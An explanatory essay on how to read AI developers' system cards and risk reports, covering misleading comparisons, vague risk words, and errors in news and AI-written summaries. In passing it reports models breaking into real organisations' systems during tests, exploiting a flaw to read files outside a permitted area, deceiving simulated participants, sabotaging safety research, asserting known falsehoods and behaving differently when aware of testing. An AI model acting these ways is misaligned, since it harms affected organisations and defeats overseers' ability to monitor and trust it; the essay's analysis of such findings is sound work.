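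Anthropic described Opus 5's behaviour in longer conversations as in line with Opus 4.8. A reader who looks up the earlier model's card may find that model compared with a still earlier one. Small declines can add up across these comparisons. If each of six releases refused half a percentage point fewer harmful requests than the one before, the developer could fairly call each model comparable to its predecessor, yet the sixth would refuse three percentage points fewer than the model that preceded the first.

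A general verdict can also hide changes that matter to a particular buyer. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in those about tracking and surveillance, which matters to a police force. It was also slightly more likely to give a harmful answer to a single request, mainly about illegal substances, which matters to an addiction clinic. The model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. But according to the card's next sentence, Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

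An accurate comparison with an earlier model can still give readers poor protection. When Mythos 5 launched in June, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", based on its automated assessment. In August the UK institute disclosed the runs in which the model had affected real organisations. By September Anthropic had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

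Relative figures can also make a change sound worse than it is. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, drew attention to the Fable 5 card's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. Any such increase deserves an explanation, but a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is a different problem from a rise from 10% to 70%. Similarly, OpenAI's headline result for GPT-6 Astra, about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol, could mean 5 against 10 or 500 against 1,000. A buyer should ask for the count and the total. The buyer also needs a more useful comparison than the developer's previous model, such as a rival product or the staff who do the work now.

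### Catastrophe is in scope, and most everyday error is not

In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic concludes that "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low". Readers disagree about what "low" means, but "catastrophic" and "misalignment" matter more here because they limit the conclusion to disasters caused by a model acting against its developer's intentions. If a benefits office's chatbot wrongly told one claimant in fifty that they did not qualify, the office would have a scandal, but none of those errors would count against Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic states this scope in the sentence itself, so a manager who tells the board that "Anthropic rates the product low risk" is solely responsible for the mistake.

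System cards contain some evidence on everyday errors, but it is easy to overlook. In the table of contents of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card, health starts on page 17, hallucinations on page 19 and alignment on page 20. Alignment and the related chapter on monitoring take up about 50 pages. The only section listed under hallucinations covers cases that users had flagged. These cases can help show whether a new model repeats known mistakes, but not how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work.

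Three findings in the Fable 5.1 card would probably interest a public buyer more than anything in it about weapons:

- On factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.
- It went along more often than recent Claude models with system prompts telling it to assert things it had internally represented as false, when the harm seemed low.
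- The quality of its output varies by language.

The first caveat matters to an office that would rather have no answer than a wrong one. The second matters to anyone buying through a vendor, because the vendor writes the system prompt and the buyer may never see it. Anthropic states the third in a five-word sentence on page 11, in a section on training data that few buyers would think to read. A hospital with many patients who don't speak English should test the product in their languages.

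These findings don't include error rates for particular jobs, so those still have to come from the vendor and a local trial.

### The developer chose what to include

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in September 2026 that the developer chooses what to include in a system card. Some selection is unavoidable, since a company runs more tests than anyone would want to read about. But buyers and others outside the company cannot see what it left out, or why. The supporting documents are selective too. The September card relies on the August risk report, and the public copy of that report is redacted.

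References to outside testing can mislead readers about how independent a card's conclusions are. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic writes that external testing "produced findings consistent with" its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also names METR among the groups that tested the model before release. A director could reasonably infer that METR had checked and approved the company's conclusion.

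METR's (2026) summary of its Opus 5.5 tests describes a preliminary evaluation with five tasks and ten business days of access. The work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", and METR did not try to assess the model's alignment. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR received no payment. The evaluation is useful evidence because an expert outside group saw nothing that contradicted the company. It falls well short of an audit, in which the auditor would decide what to examine and publish without the client's edits.

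The published summary may also be out of date. METR notes that it prepared its observations on Mythos 5.2 before finishing a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, which drew on much more internal information. It refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view. Someone who reads only the November card gets METR's earlier, less informed opinion.

Developers publish some unflattering results. In the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw during an outside test to read files beyond its permitted area. OpenAI says in its opening summary that GPT-6 Astra has become harder to monitor. These disclosures make it less likely that the companies simply hide bad news, though readers can't tell from them whether the unpublished results are similar.

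A layperson can check for one kind of omission by comparing the contents pages of a developer's last two cards and looking for tests missing from the newer one. The developer may have a good reason for leaving a test out, such as models already scoring near the maximum or a better test replacing it. If the new card doesn't give a reason, the buyer can ask the supplier what the model scored the last time the developer ran the test.

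## How do readers turn risk words into probabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI state their most serious conclusions in words such as "very low", "somewhat unlikely" and "Critical". Neither company appears to have tied these words to probabilities, so readers have to supply their own. Experiments with climate reports and medicine leaflets suggest that readers' estimates will vary widely and often differ greatly from what the writer meant. Some of the labels don't describe a probability.

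### The two companies' scales

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four catastrophic risks. It rates the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by a model and from known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rates new kinds of weapon "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The summary gives no percentages for these ratings.

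In a footnote a few pages later, Anthropic writes that it concentrates on sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of certain catastrophes, such as a rise of 50% or more. That rise is relative to the existing likelihood, so readers can't tell from it how large the risk is.

Anthropic has also explained its ratings by rewording them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation of "very low but not negligible", which is that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute "significantly" to later catastrophe. This doesn't help readers who are unsure what "very low" means, because they will be just as unsure what "significant" means.

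Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses a finer scale because it builds its misalignment rating from a series of smaller claims. In one, Anthropic calls it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe misalignment that is widespread in their behaviour but still unknown. Of the four lines of evidence it offers, two suggest that the problem is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely".

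Weaker pieces of evidence can add up to a stronger conclusion, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, and thinks that each "unlikely" would reduce the chance to 20% on its own and each "somewhat unlikely" to 30%. If the four are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

(0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) ≈ 0.011

A reader can't tell from the words "very unlikely" alone whether the chance is closer to 1% or 20%. It could be about 1% if the four claims are independent, but it could stay near 20% if they all rest on the same assumption. They seem to share one. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of its claims would fail if its models were good at acting covertly.

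OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sorts models into tiers. A High ability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures describe how bad the harm would be but don't estimate how likely it is.

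| Label | Company | What it describes | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1, CB-2 | Anthropic | What a model can do | No probability of harm |
| "Very low", "low" | Anthropic | Risk that remains after safeguards | None beside the rating |
| "Very unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely" | Anthropic | One step in a longer argument | None beside the claim |
| High, Critical | OpenAI | What a model can do | Size of the harm only |

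### Ability and remaining risk

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" describe how much harm a model could do, whereas Anthropic's "low" describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Similarly, a hospital's morphine could kill many patients, but a locked cabinet and a register keep the risk low.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in its top cybersecurity tier. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the model built working attacks on a browser and on the core of an operating system during testing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol has the same cybersecurity and biology ratings as GPT-6.2 Astra but is rated below High for self-improvement.

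Anthropic's "low, but still not negligible" for known weapons describes the risk it expects to remain after its safeguards. OpenAI's "High" for biology is a rating of dangerous ability and doesn't cover that remaining risk. A procurement officer who compares the two ratings might wrongly conclude that Anthropic sells the safer product, even though Anthropic also treats its strongest models as having crossed a threshold for dangerous biological ability. To compare the remaining risks, the officer would have to look for OpenAI's account of its safeguards.

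OpenAI has also changed what its ratings measure, which can confuse readers. In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, it scored *risk* from Low to Critical, before and after safeguards, and said it would release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards. The 2025 version kept the words High and Critical but used them for capability. A director who remembers the old rule could reasonably wonder why a "Critical" model is on sale.

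A model can have a worrying ability and still pose a low remaining risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Even a rating of remaining risk isn't simply a probability. In the August report, Anthropic treats risk from misalignment as expected harm, which has three factors:

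risk = chance that the problem exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected death toll as a 10% chance of one that kills 100,000, so a reader can't infer either percentage from a risk rating of "low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) nevertheless reported that Anthropic had estimated a "very low" *chance* of harm from sabotage. A board secretary summarising the same rating could easily make the same mistake.

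### What people make of "very likely" and "rare"

Even the people who choose a risk word may not agree on its meaning. In 1951 American intelligence officials warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

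The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines its risk words as probabilities. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended. Giving readers the table of definitions helped little, but printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence helped more.

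Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014). Roughly a quarter of answers matched the panel's definitions when readers had only the table, and about 40% did when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the words.

A later experiment with intelligence terms found a larger benefit. For *Verbal Probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested 924 people on the scale that US intelligence agencies use. Without definitions, 32% of interpretations fitted the official meaning, compared with 66% when the numerical range appeared in brackets after each word. Putting the definitions in a pop-up or behind a link did not substantially improve interpretations, presumably because few people look up a word they think they know. A glossary at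 the back of a 200-page system card would probably do no better.

European rules for medicine leaflets also give fixed meanings to ordinary words. *Provision of Information About Drug Side-Effects to Patients* (2002), by Dianne Berry, Peter Knapp and Theo Raynor, reports what members of the public understood those words to mean.

| Word | Official share of patients affected | Average lay estimate |
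|---|---|---|
| Very common | More than 10% | 65% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 45% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 8% |
| Very rare | Less than 0.01% | 4% |

The estimate for "common" was four and a half times the top of the official range, and the estimate for "very rare" was at least 400 times too high. A few very large guesses can raise an average, so the typical reader may have been closer. The regulators are also partly to blame, since few English speakers would call something that happens to 2% of people "common".

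In *Comparison of Two Methods of Presenting Risk Information to Patients About the Side Effects of Medicines* (2004), the same researchers described the risks of statins to 120 heart patients taking them, using either words or percentages. Patients who read that constipation was "common" estimated its likelihood at 34% on average, compared with 8% for those who read the true figure of 2.5%. For pancreatitis, described as either "rare" or 0.04%, the average estimates were 18% and 2%. Both groups overestimated the risks, but patients given percentages did so by much less.

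Rebecca Webster, John Weinman and James Rubin surveyed 1,003 adults in England for *People's Understanding of Verbal Risk Descriptors in Patient Information Leaflets* (2017). They confirmed the overestimates and tested alternatives such as "unlikely" and "low chance". The answers fell into two groups, one for words suggesting high risk and one for words suggesting low risk. Within each group, adding "very" made almost no difference. If directors read the same way, they miss much of the distinction between Anthropic's "low" and "very low", including the company's change from one to the other in August.

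None of these experiments involved directors or AI. People who handle risk professionally may do better, although Kent's colleagues did such work and still disagreed about what the same phrase meant.

### The same word for a rash and a catastrophe

People might call a 5% chance of rain very low, but few would say that of a 5% chance of a plane crash. Writers adjust their words to the stakes, so readers have to guess how large the adjustment was.

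Readers also use their knowledge of how common an event is. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton showed in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990) that people gave the same phrase a higher probability when it described a more common medical condition. Because the worst conditions tend to be rare, this effect should lower estimates for severe outcomes.

Readers may raise their estimate of a risk if they suspect that the writer is softening bad news. For *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to imagine a doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia or, in another version, from deafness. People tended to judge deafness more probable, partly because they thought the doctor was softening bad news. A laboratory selling a model also has reasons to do this, so one director may read "very low" as close to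 zero while another reads it as a polite way of admitting a higher risk.

"Low" also depends on the comparison. In its risk report for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A headline could quote either half. The company also uses "marginal" risk to mean what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and "absolute" risk to mean the risk across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. A hospital trustee would be more likely to read "absolute" risk as the chance of something going wrong at the hospital.

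Suppose, as an invented example, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1 in 100,000 with the old model to 1 in 10,000 with the new one. The risk is ten times higher but still much lower than most of the risks a board discusses, such as a serious data breach. However, American nuclear regulators also use 1 in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, an accident that need not kill anyone. Someone could fairly describe the new model's risk as sharply higher, low or unacceptable.

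### What "3 in 1,000" improves

A number can be ambiguous too. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what that forecast meant. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. Many others thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the region.

Writing "3 in 1,000" instead of "0.3%" encourages the writer to specify what is being counted, which for an AI product might be answers, conversations, users or working days. An error in 3 of every 1,000 answers could affect most people who use a chatbot daily for a year.

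Counts help most when readers have to combine several figures. Researchers call them natural frequencies when they follow one group of cases through each step. Suppose a monitor checks an AI agent's work. Serious misconduct occurs in 0.1% of tasks, the monitor catches 90% of it, and it wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks. Many people would guess that a flag is usually right. The counts make the answer easier to see:

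- Of 10,000 tasks, 10 involve serious misconduct, and the monitor flags 9 of them.
- Of the 9,990 harmless tasks, it flags about 100.
- So only 9 of about 109 flags, or 8%, are real.

In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors problems of this kind about medical tests. The doctors answered correctly 10% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (2017), by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs, combined two decades of such experiments and found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, which still left three quarters wrong.

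For a single risk, counts have a much smaller advantage over percentages, which often work just as well. Counts can also mislead, because people notice the first number more than the second. In Kimihiko Yamagishi's *When a 12.86% Mortality Is More Dangerous Than 24.14%* (1997), participants rated a disease that killed 1,286 people in 10,000 as riskier than one that killed 24.14 in 100. A buyer comparing "1 in 40" with "3 in 200" should first convert both to the same total, which gives 5 in 200 and 3 in 200.

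### Should laboratories give numbers?

Laboratories already have counts for some questions, such as how many tasks a monitor flagged or how many requests a model refused, and they have little excuse for reporting those only in words. The dispute over whether to use numbers or words is about catastrophes that have never happened.

The argument against using numbers is that nobody has a defensible one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A figure such as 0.02% would rest on judgement at every step. It would still look like a measurement, and people would repeat it without the assumptions behind it.

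There is also a mathematical problem with very small figures. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning can matter more than the result of the reasoning. Suppose a careful argument puts a risk at 1 in 100,000. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then:

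(0.98 × 0.00001) + (0.02 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00021

That is about 1 in 4,800, or roughly 20 times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Anthropic seems to have allowed for something similar when it chose "low" in August, because Mowshowitz read its combined claims as still supporting "very low". The word "low" therefore covers both the size of the risk and the company's doubts about its own argument, and a reader can't separate the two.

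A laboratory that is unsure how large a risk is can give a range and state its confidence in that range. For example, it could write that it puts the yearly risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, with low confidence, and list what would change its estimate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already uses one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence in the evidence.

Companies may fear that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). In five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website, participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw a single figure, some a figure with a range, and others a figure with a verbal warning that it might be higher or lower. The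 range reduced trust only slightly. The verbal warning, which is closer to what laboratories write now, tended to reduce it more.

Those were official statistics with fairly narrow margins, and a range whose top is 100 times its bottom might look like an admission of ignorance. Admitting that evidence is weak does seem to reduce trust. In *The Effects of Quality of Evidence Communication on Perception of Public Health Information About COVID-19* (2021), Claudia Schneider and colleagues gave people information about eye protection against COVID-19. People told that the evidence was of low quality trusted the information less, while those told nothing about its quality reacted much like those told that it was high. It was reasonable for the first group to lose trust, but the people told nothing may have trusted the information more than they should have.

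The same argument arose over nuclear power. In 1975 a large American study estimated the probability of reactor accidents. Reviewers objected that its margins of error were far too narrow, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Although opponents of numerical risk estimates can fairly cite this as a warning, the reviewers could identify the mistake because the study had stated its margins of error. Regulators went on to adopt the study's method.

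Outside reviewers of AI risk have less information. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Without a number, it is hard to tell whether METR's and Anthropic's estimates differed by a factor of ten or a thousand. The two later agreed on "low", but each could have a different figure in mind.

Some people inside the laboratories do offer figures. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one. This estimate is compatible with the company's "low" rating, because the researcher was talking about AI in general and the rating covers Anthropic's current models. It is also one person's judgement, with no track record to check it against.

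The case against giving a single precise figure for the chance of a catastrophe is strong, but it is much weaker against giving a wide range. A laboratory that can choose between "low" and "very low" must have some idea of where one ends and the other begins, even if the boundary is vague. A director can ask about that boundary without demanding a forecast, for example by asking whether a yearly chance of 1 in 100 would still count as "low", and whether 1 in 10,000 would.

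## What is lost when someone else summarises the card?

Directors and officials probably learn about most system cards from an announcement, a news story, a colleague's briefing or an AI-written digest. In two cases from 2026, several news outlets repeated Anthropic's most quotable words but left out how serious a finding was, what it applied to or why the company had reached it. Outside reviewers can catch such mistakes, but people tend to shorten the reviewers' verdicts too.

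### Help with chemical weapons, "in small ways"

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February, Anthropic ran new tests in which the model used a computer as a person would, by clicking and typing on the screen. Opus 4.6 and its predecessor both showed "elevated susceptibility to harmful misuse" in this setting. The system card's examples included "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development".

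The launch announcement reported a low overall rate of misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with misuse. This described the average fairly, but a customer who read only the announcement would not have learned about the exception. Days later, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model repeated the card's main findings, and journalists worked from that.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* and Indian broadcaster NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* both quote the sentence with its qualification. But the NDTV article also paraphrases the finding twice, and leaves out the qualification both times.

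| Version | Description of the finding | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| System card and risk report | Support "in small ways" for efforts toward chemical weapons, in new computer-use tests | Nothing |
| Axios | The same words, with the setting | Very little |
| NDTV, quotation | The same words, with the setting | Very little |
| NDTV, opening paragraph | "instances where the AI assisted in developing chemical weapons" | The small scale and the test setting |
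| NDTV, AI-written summary | "The AI assisted in chemical weapon development" | The small scale and the test setting |

NDTV labels its summary as AI-generated and reviewed by the newsroom. The opening paragraph has the same omission, so the software may have copied it.

NDTV also conflated two findings. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly in one simulated environment, the model was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants. NDTV's opening attributes the chemical weapons result to the same cause, although that result came from different tests.

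Further down, NDTV wrongly reassured readers that prompting can correct the model's misbehaviour. Anthropic had written that better instructions fixed some of the model's overeager behaviour in coding. Better instructions did not reduce it when the model operated a computer through its screen, the setting where it had also helped with weapons.

Axios made a smaller mistake in February, when it reported Anthropic's rating of the risk from sabotage as "low, but not negligible". Anthropic had written "very low but not negligible". In August Anthropic raised its rating to "low", and a risk officer relying on the Axios story would have seen no change.

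The rating and the headline were also about different risks. Anthropic was rating harm that a model causes largely by itself, while the chemical weapons finding is about people misusing it. Axios explained this, but anyone who remembered only the headline and the rating could conclude that Anthropic thought Claude was unlikely to help criminals.

For a buyer, the omission of the setting matters at least as much as the omission of "small ways". A council that uses Claude only to draft letters has little reason to worry about this result, but one that plans to let the model operate staff computers should ask the supplier about it. Because NDTV's opening paragraph leaves out the setting, it would alarm both councils equally.

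### How a catastrophic risk became a "smaller hazard"

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August, SiliconANGLE reported that the change concerned "Threat Model 2", which it said "encompasses smaller hazards", such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. According to SiliconANGLE, only "Threat Model 1" covered catastrophic harm.

The contents pages alone show that this is wrong. Anthropic lists misalignment as "Autonomy threat model 1", and several of the claims under it are explicitly about catastrophic harm. The chapter is number 2, which may explain the confusion.

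SiliconANGLE's phrase about tampering comes from Anthropic's definition but leaves out the ending. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had defined sabotage as tampering "in a way that raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes", for example by altering the results of safety research, and the August definition is very similar. Without that ending, the phrase could describe an office assistant that deletes the wrong files.

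Three days later, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) repeated the wrong category and the "smaller hazards". Both outlets also wrote that in June Anthropic had disclosed cyberattacks by three of its models, but the disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, is dated July 30. SC Media credited SiliconANGLE, so the two stories amount to one source, and checking one against the other would not have revealed these errors.

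Both outlets correctly reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, but that was only part of its reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the other part, that the company's arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain, and Mowshowitz agrees that the uncertainty justified the higher rating.

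The Next Web goes slightly too far in concluding that Anthropic was responding to uncertainty and had no new evidence. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, and the company began the review that found this only after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in on July 21. These incidents were evidence about how well Anthropic notices problems. Mowshowitz makes much the same point when asking whether Anthropic would notice more serious misbehaviour.

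Other accounts of the August report contain different mistakes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news story, explains the rating as the likelihood that a model will break its engineers' rules. That can't be right, since the same story describes Anthropic's models breaking those rules several times. The translation also makes the change look larger, because the Chinese labels mean roughly "extremely low" and "relatively low".

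OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, with a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. According to the entry, Anthropic will not release an internal model called Model 2 "due to increased concerns" about misalignment and cybersecurity. But in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Safety may still have been a motive, and Mowshowitz lists it among several plausible ones, but the entry states it as fact. The entry's title is also wrong, since Anthropic's three risk ratings in August covered misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, with no separate rating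 for cybersecurity.

An accurate summary can also leave out the most important finding. The Next Web argues that most coverage of the August report did this by leading with misalignment. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it said the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely. It also raised its February rating for this risk, again from "very low" to "low".

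Anthropic changed the wording of two ratings in the same way, but for different reasons. A briefing could easily mistakenly give the contractor problem as the reason for the change to the misalignment rating. Someone who checked the problem and the change separately would find that both looked correct.

Suppose a bank's risk officer has one line in a board paper to summarise the August report. If the officer relies on the two trade stories, that line might read, "Anthropic raises risk of minor system tampering after June hacks." This gets both the severity and the date wrong. An accurate version is only slightly longer: "Anthropic raises catastrophic misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents."

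### Where exaggeration enters

These two cases are memorable for their mistakes, so they can't show how often summaries go wrong. The best evidence on that comes from health research. For *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (2014), Petroc Sumner and colleagues collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and compared each one with the paper behind it and with 668 news stories about the research. They looked for advice that was stronger than the paper's, causes inferred from correlations, and conclusions about people drawn from animal studies.

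| Exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release exaggerated | News stories, if it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Universities had often exaggerated health findings in their press releases before journalists, who get much of the blame, reported them. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, since a scientist who overstates a result in a press release may do so again in an interview. Sumner and colleagues also judged accuracy against the papers, which can contain exaggerations too. Still, reporters often work closely from press releases, so the releases probably had some influence.

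In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues added releases from scientific journals, for a total of 996. They found no sign that exaggerated releases attracted more news. Releases with caveats received as much coverage as those without, although press officers might argue that a cautious release gets none. The odds that a news story contained a caveat were more than nine times higher when the release had one.

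*Claims of Causality in Health News* (2019) describes a trial that the same group then ran with nine British press offices. Rachel Adams and colleagues randomly assigned changes to 312 press releases, such as a more cautious headline or an explicit statement about cause. The random assignment had no clear effect on the news, partly because press officers often wrote cautiously whether or not the researchers had asked them to. In a comparison of the releases as published, cautious wording did tend to carry over into the news and did not appear to reduce coverage, but this is weaker evidence than a successful trial would have been.

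These results suggest that a laboratory could help preserve a caveat by putting it in the announcement, next to the result it qualifies. If the caveat appears only on page 90 of the card, the company's own summary may leave it out before any journalist sees it. Some journalists will omit a caveat even when it is in the announcement. Anthropic wrote "in small ways" in the middle of the sentence, and NDTV still left the phrase out of its opening paragraph.

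### What AI summaries do to a finding

A busy official can paste a system card into a chatbot and ask for a page of key points. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested how well this works for scientific research. They gave ten models abstracts and full articles from leading science and medical journals, and compared 4,900 summaries with the originals.

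Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original. A model might turn "the drug reduced pain in these patients" into "the drug reduces pain", or turn a finding into a recommendation that the researchers had not made. The worst performers, which included versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Some of the medical articles also had summaries by human experts, and the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI summaries than in these.

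Models told to avoid inaccuracies overgeneralised about twice as often as models simply asked for a summary. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although Anthropic's Claude models were among the most faithful.

Someone summarising a system card can easily turn a test result into a general claim. "The model refused 99% of harmful requests in this test" becomes "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests" when the summariser changes the tense and drops "in this test". Nothing then prompts the reader to ask which requests were tested, in which language or with which filters.

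The models in that study are all old now, and today's may be more careful. Scientific abstracts are also shorter and tidier than a 200-page card, so the study's figures could overstate or understate the problem for cards. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries check about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. But the assistants had to find their own sources, which is harder than summarising a document supplied by the user.

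An official can reduce the risk by asking the chatbot to quote the exact sentence behind each point, with its page number, and then checking the two or three most important quotes against the card. This takes a few minutes and would expose a changed tense or a missing "in small ways", but not an important finding that the chatbot left out.

### Reviewers who judge as well as summarise

Some intermediaries also judge whether the developer's conclusion is justified. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low.

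Their main reason was the models' limited abilities. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods in the report would detect a higher risk.

"METR agrees that the risk is low" is accurate but leaves out METR's reason, which a board most needs to know. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the conclusion weakens as models become more capable. METR assessed the models Anthropic had in July, and the company has since released stronger ones. A director who read only the summary would have no reason to ask for a new review.

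The review also shows what an outside expert can add. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that journalists, directors and procurement officers could not see because Anthropic had withheld them from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

But they worked from that one document and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. According to METR, Anthropic removed nothing, and the conclusions did not change during its checks.

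METR had much more information for its November review of the report's section on automated research, because Anthropic supplied extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so. A buyer who sees "reviewed by METR" should find out which kind of review it was.

METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 sabotage report a month after the news stories, and it also criticised Anthropic's methods while agreeing with some of its conclusions. It disagreed mainly about the alignment tests, because it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened them. That is a more serious problem for Anthropic's rating than anything in the chemical weapons headlines, but a reader who relied on the February coverage would have missed it.

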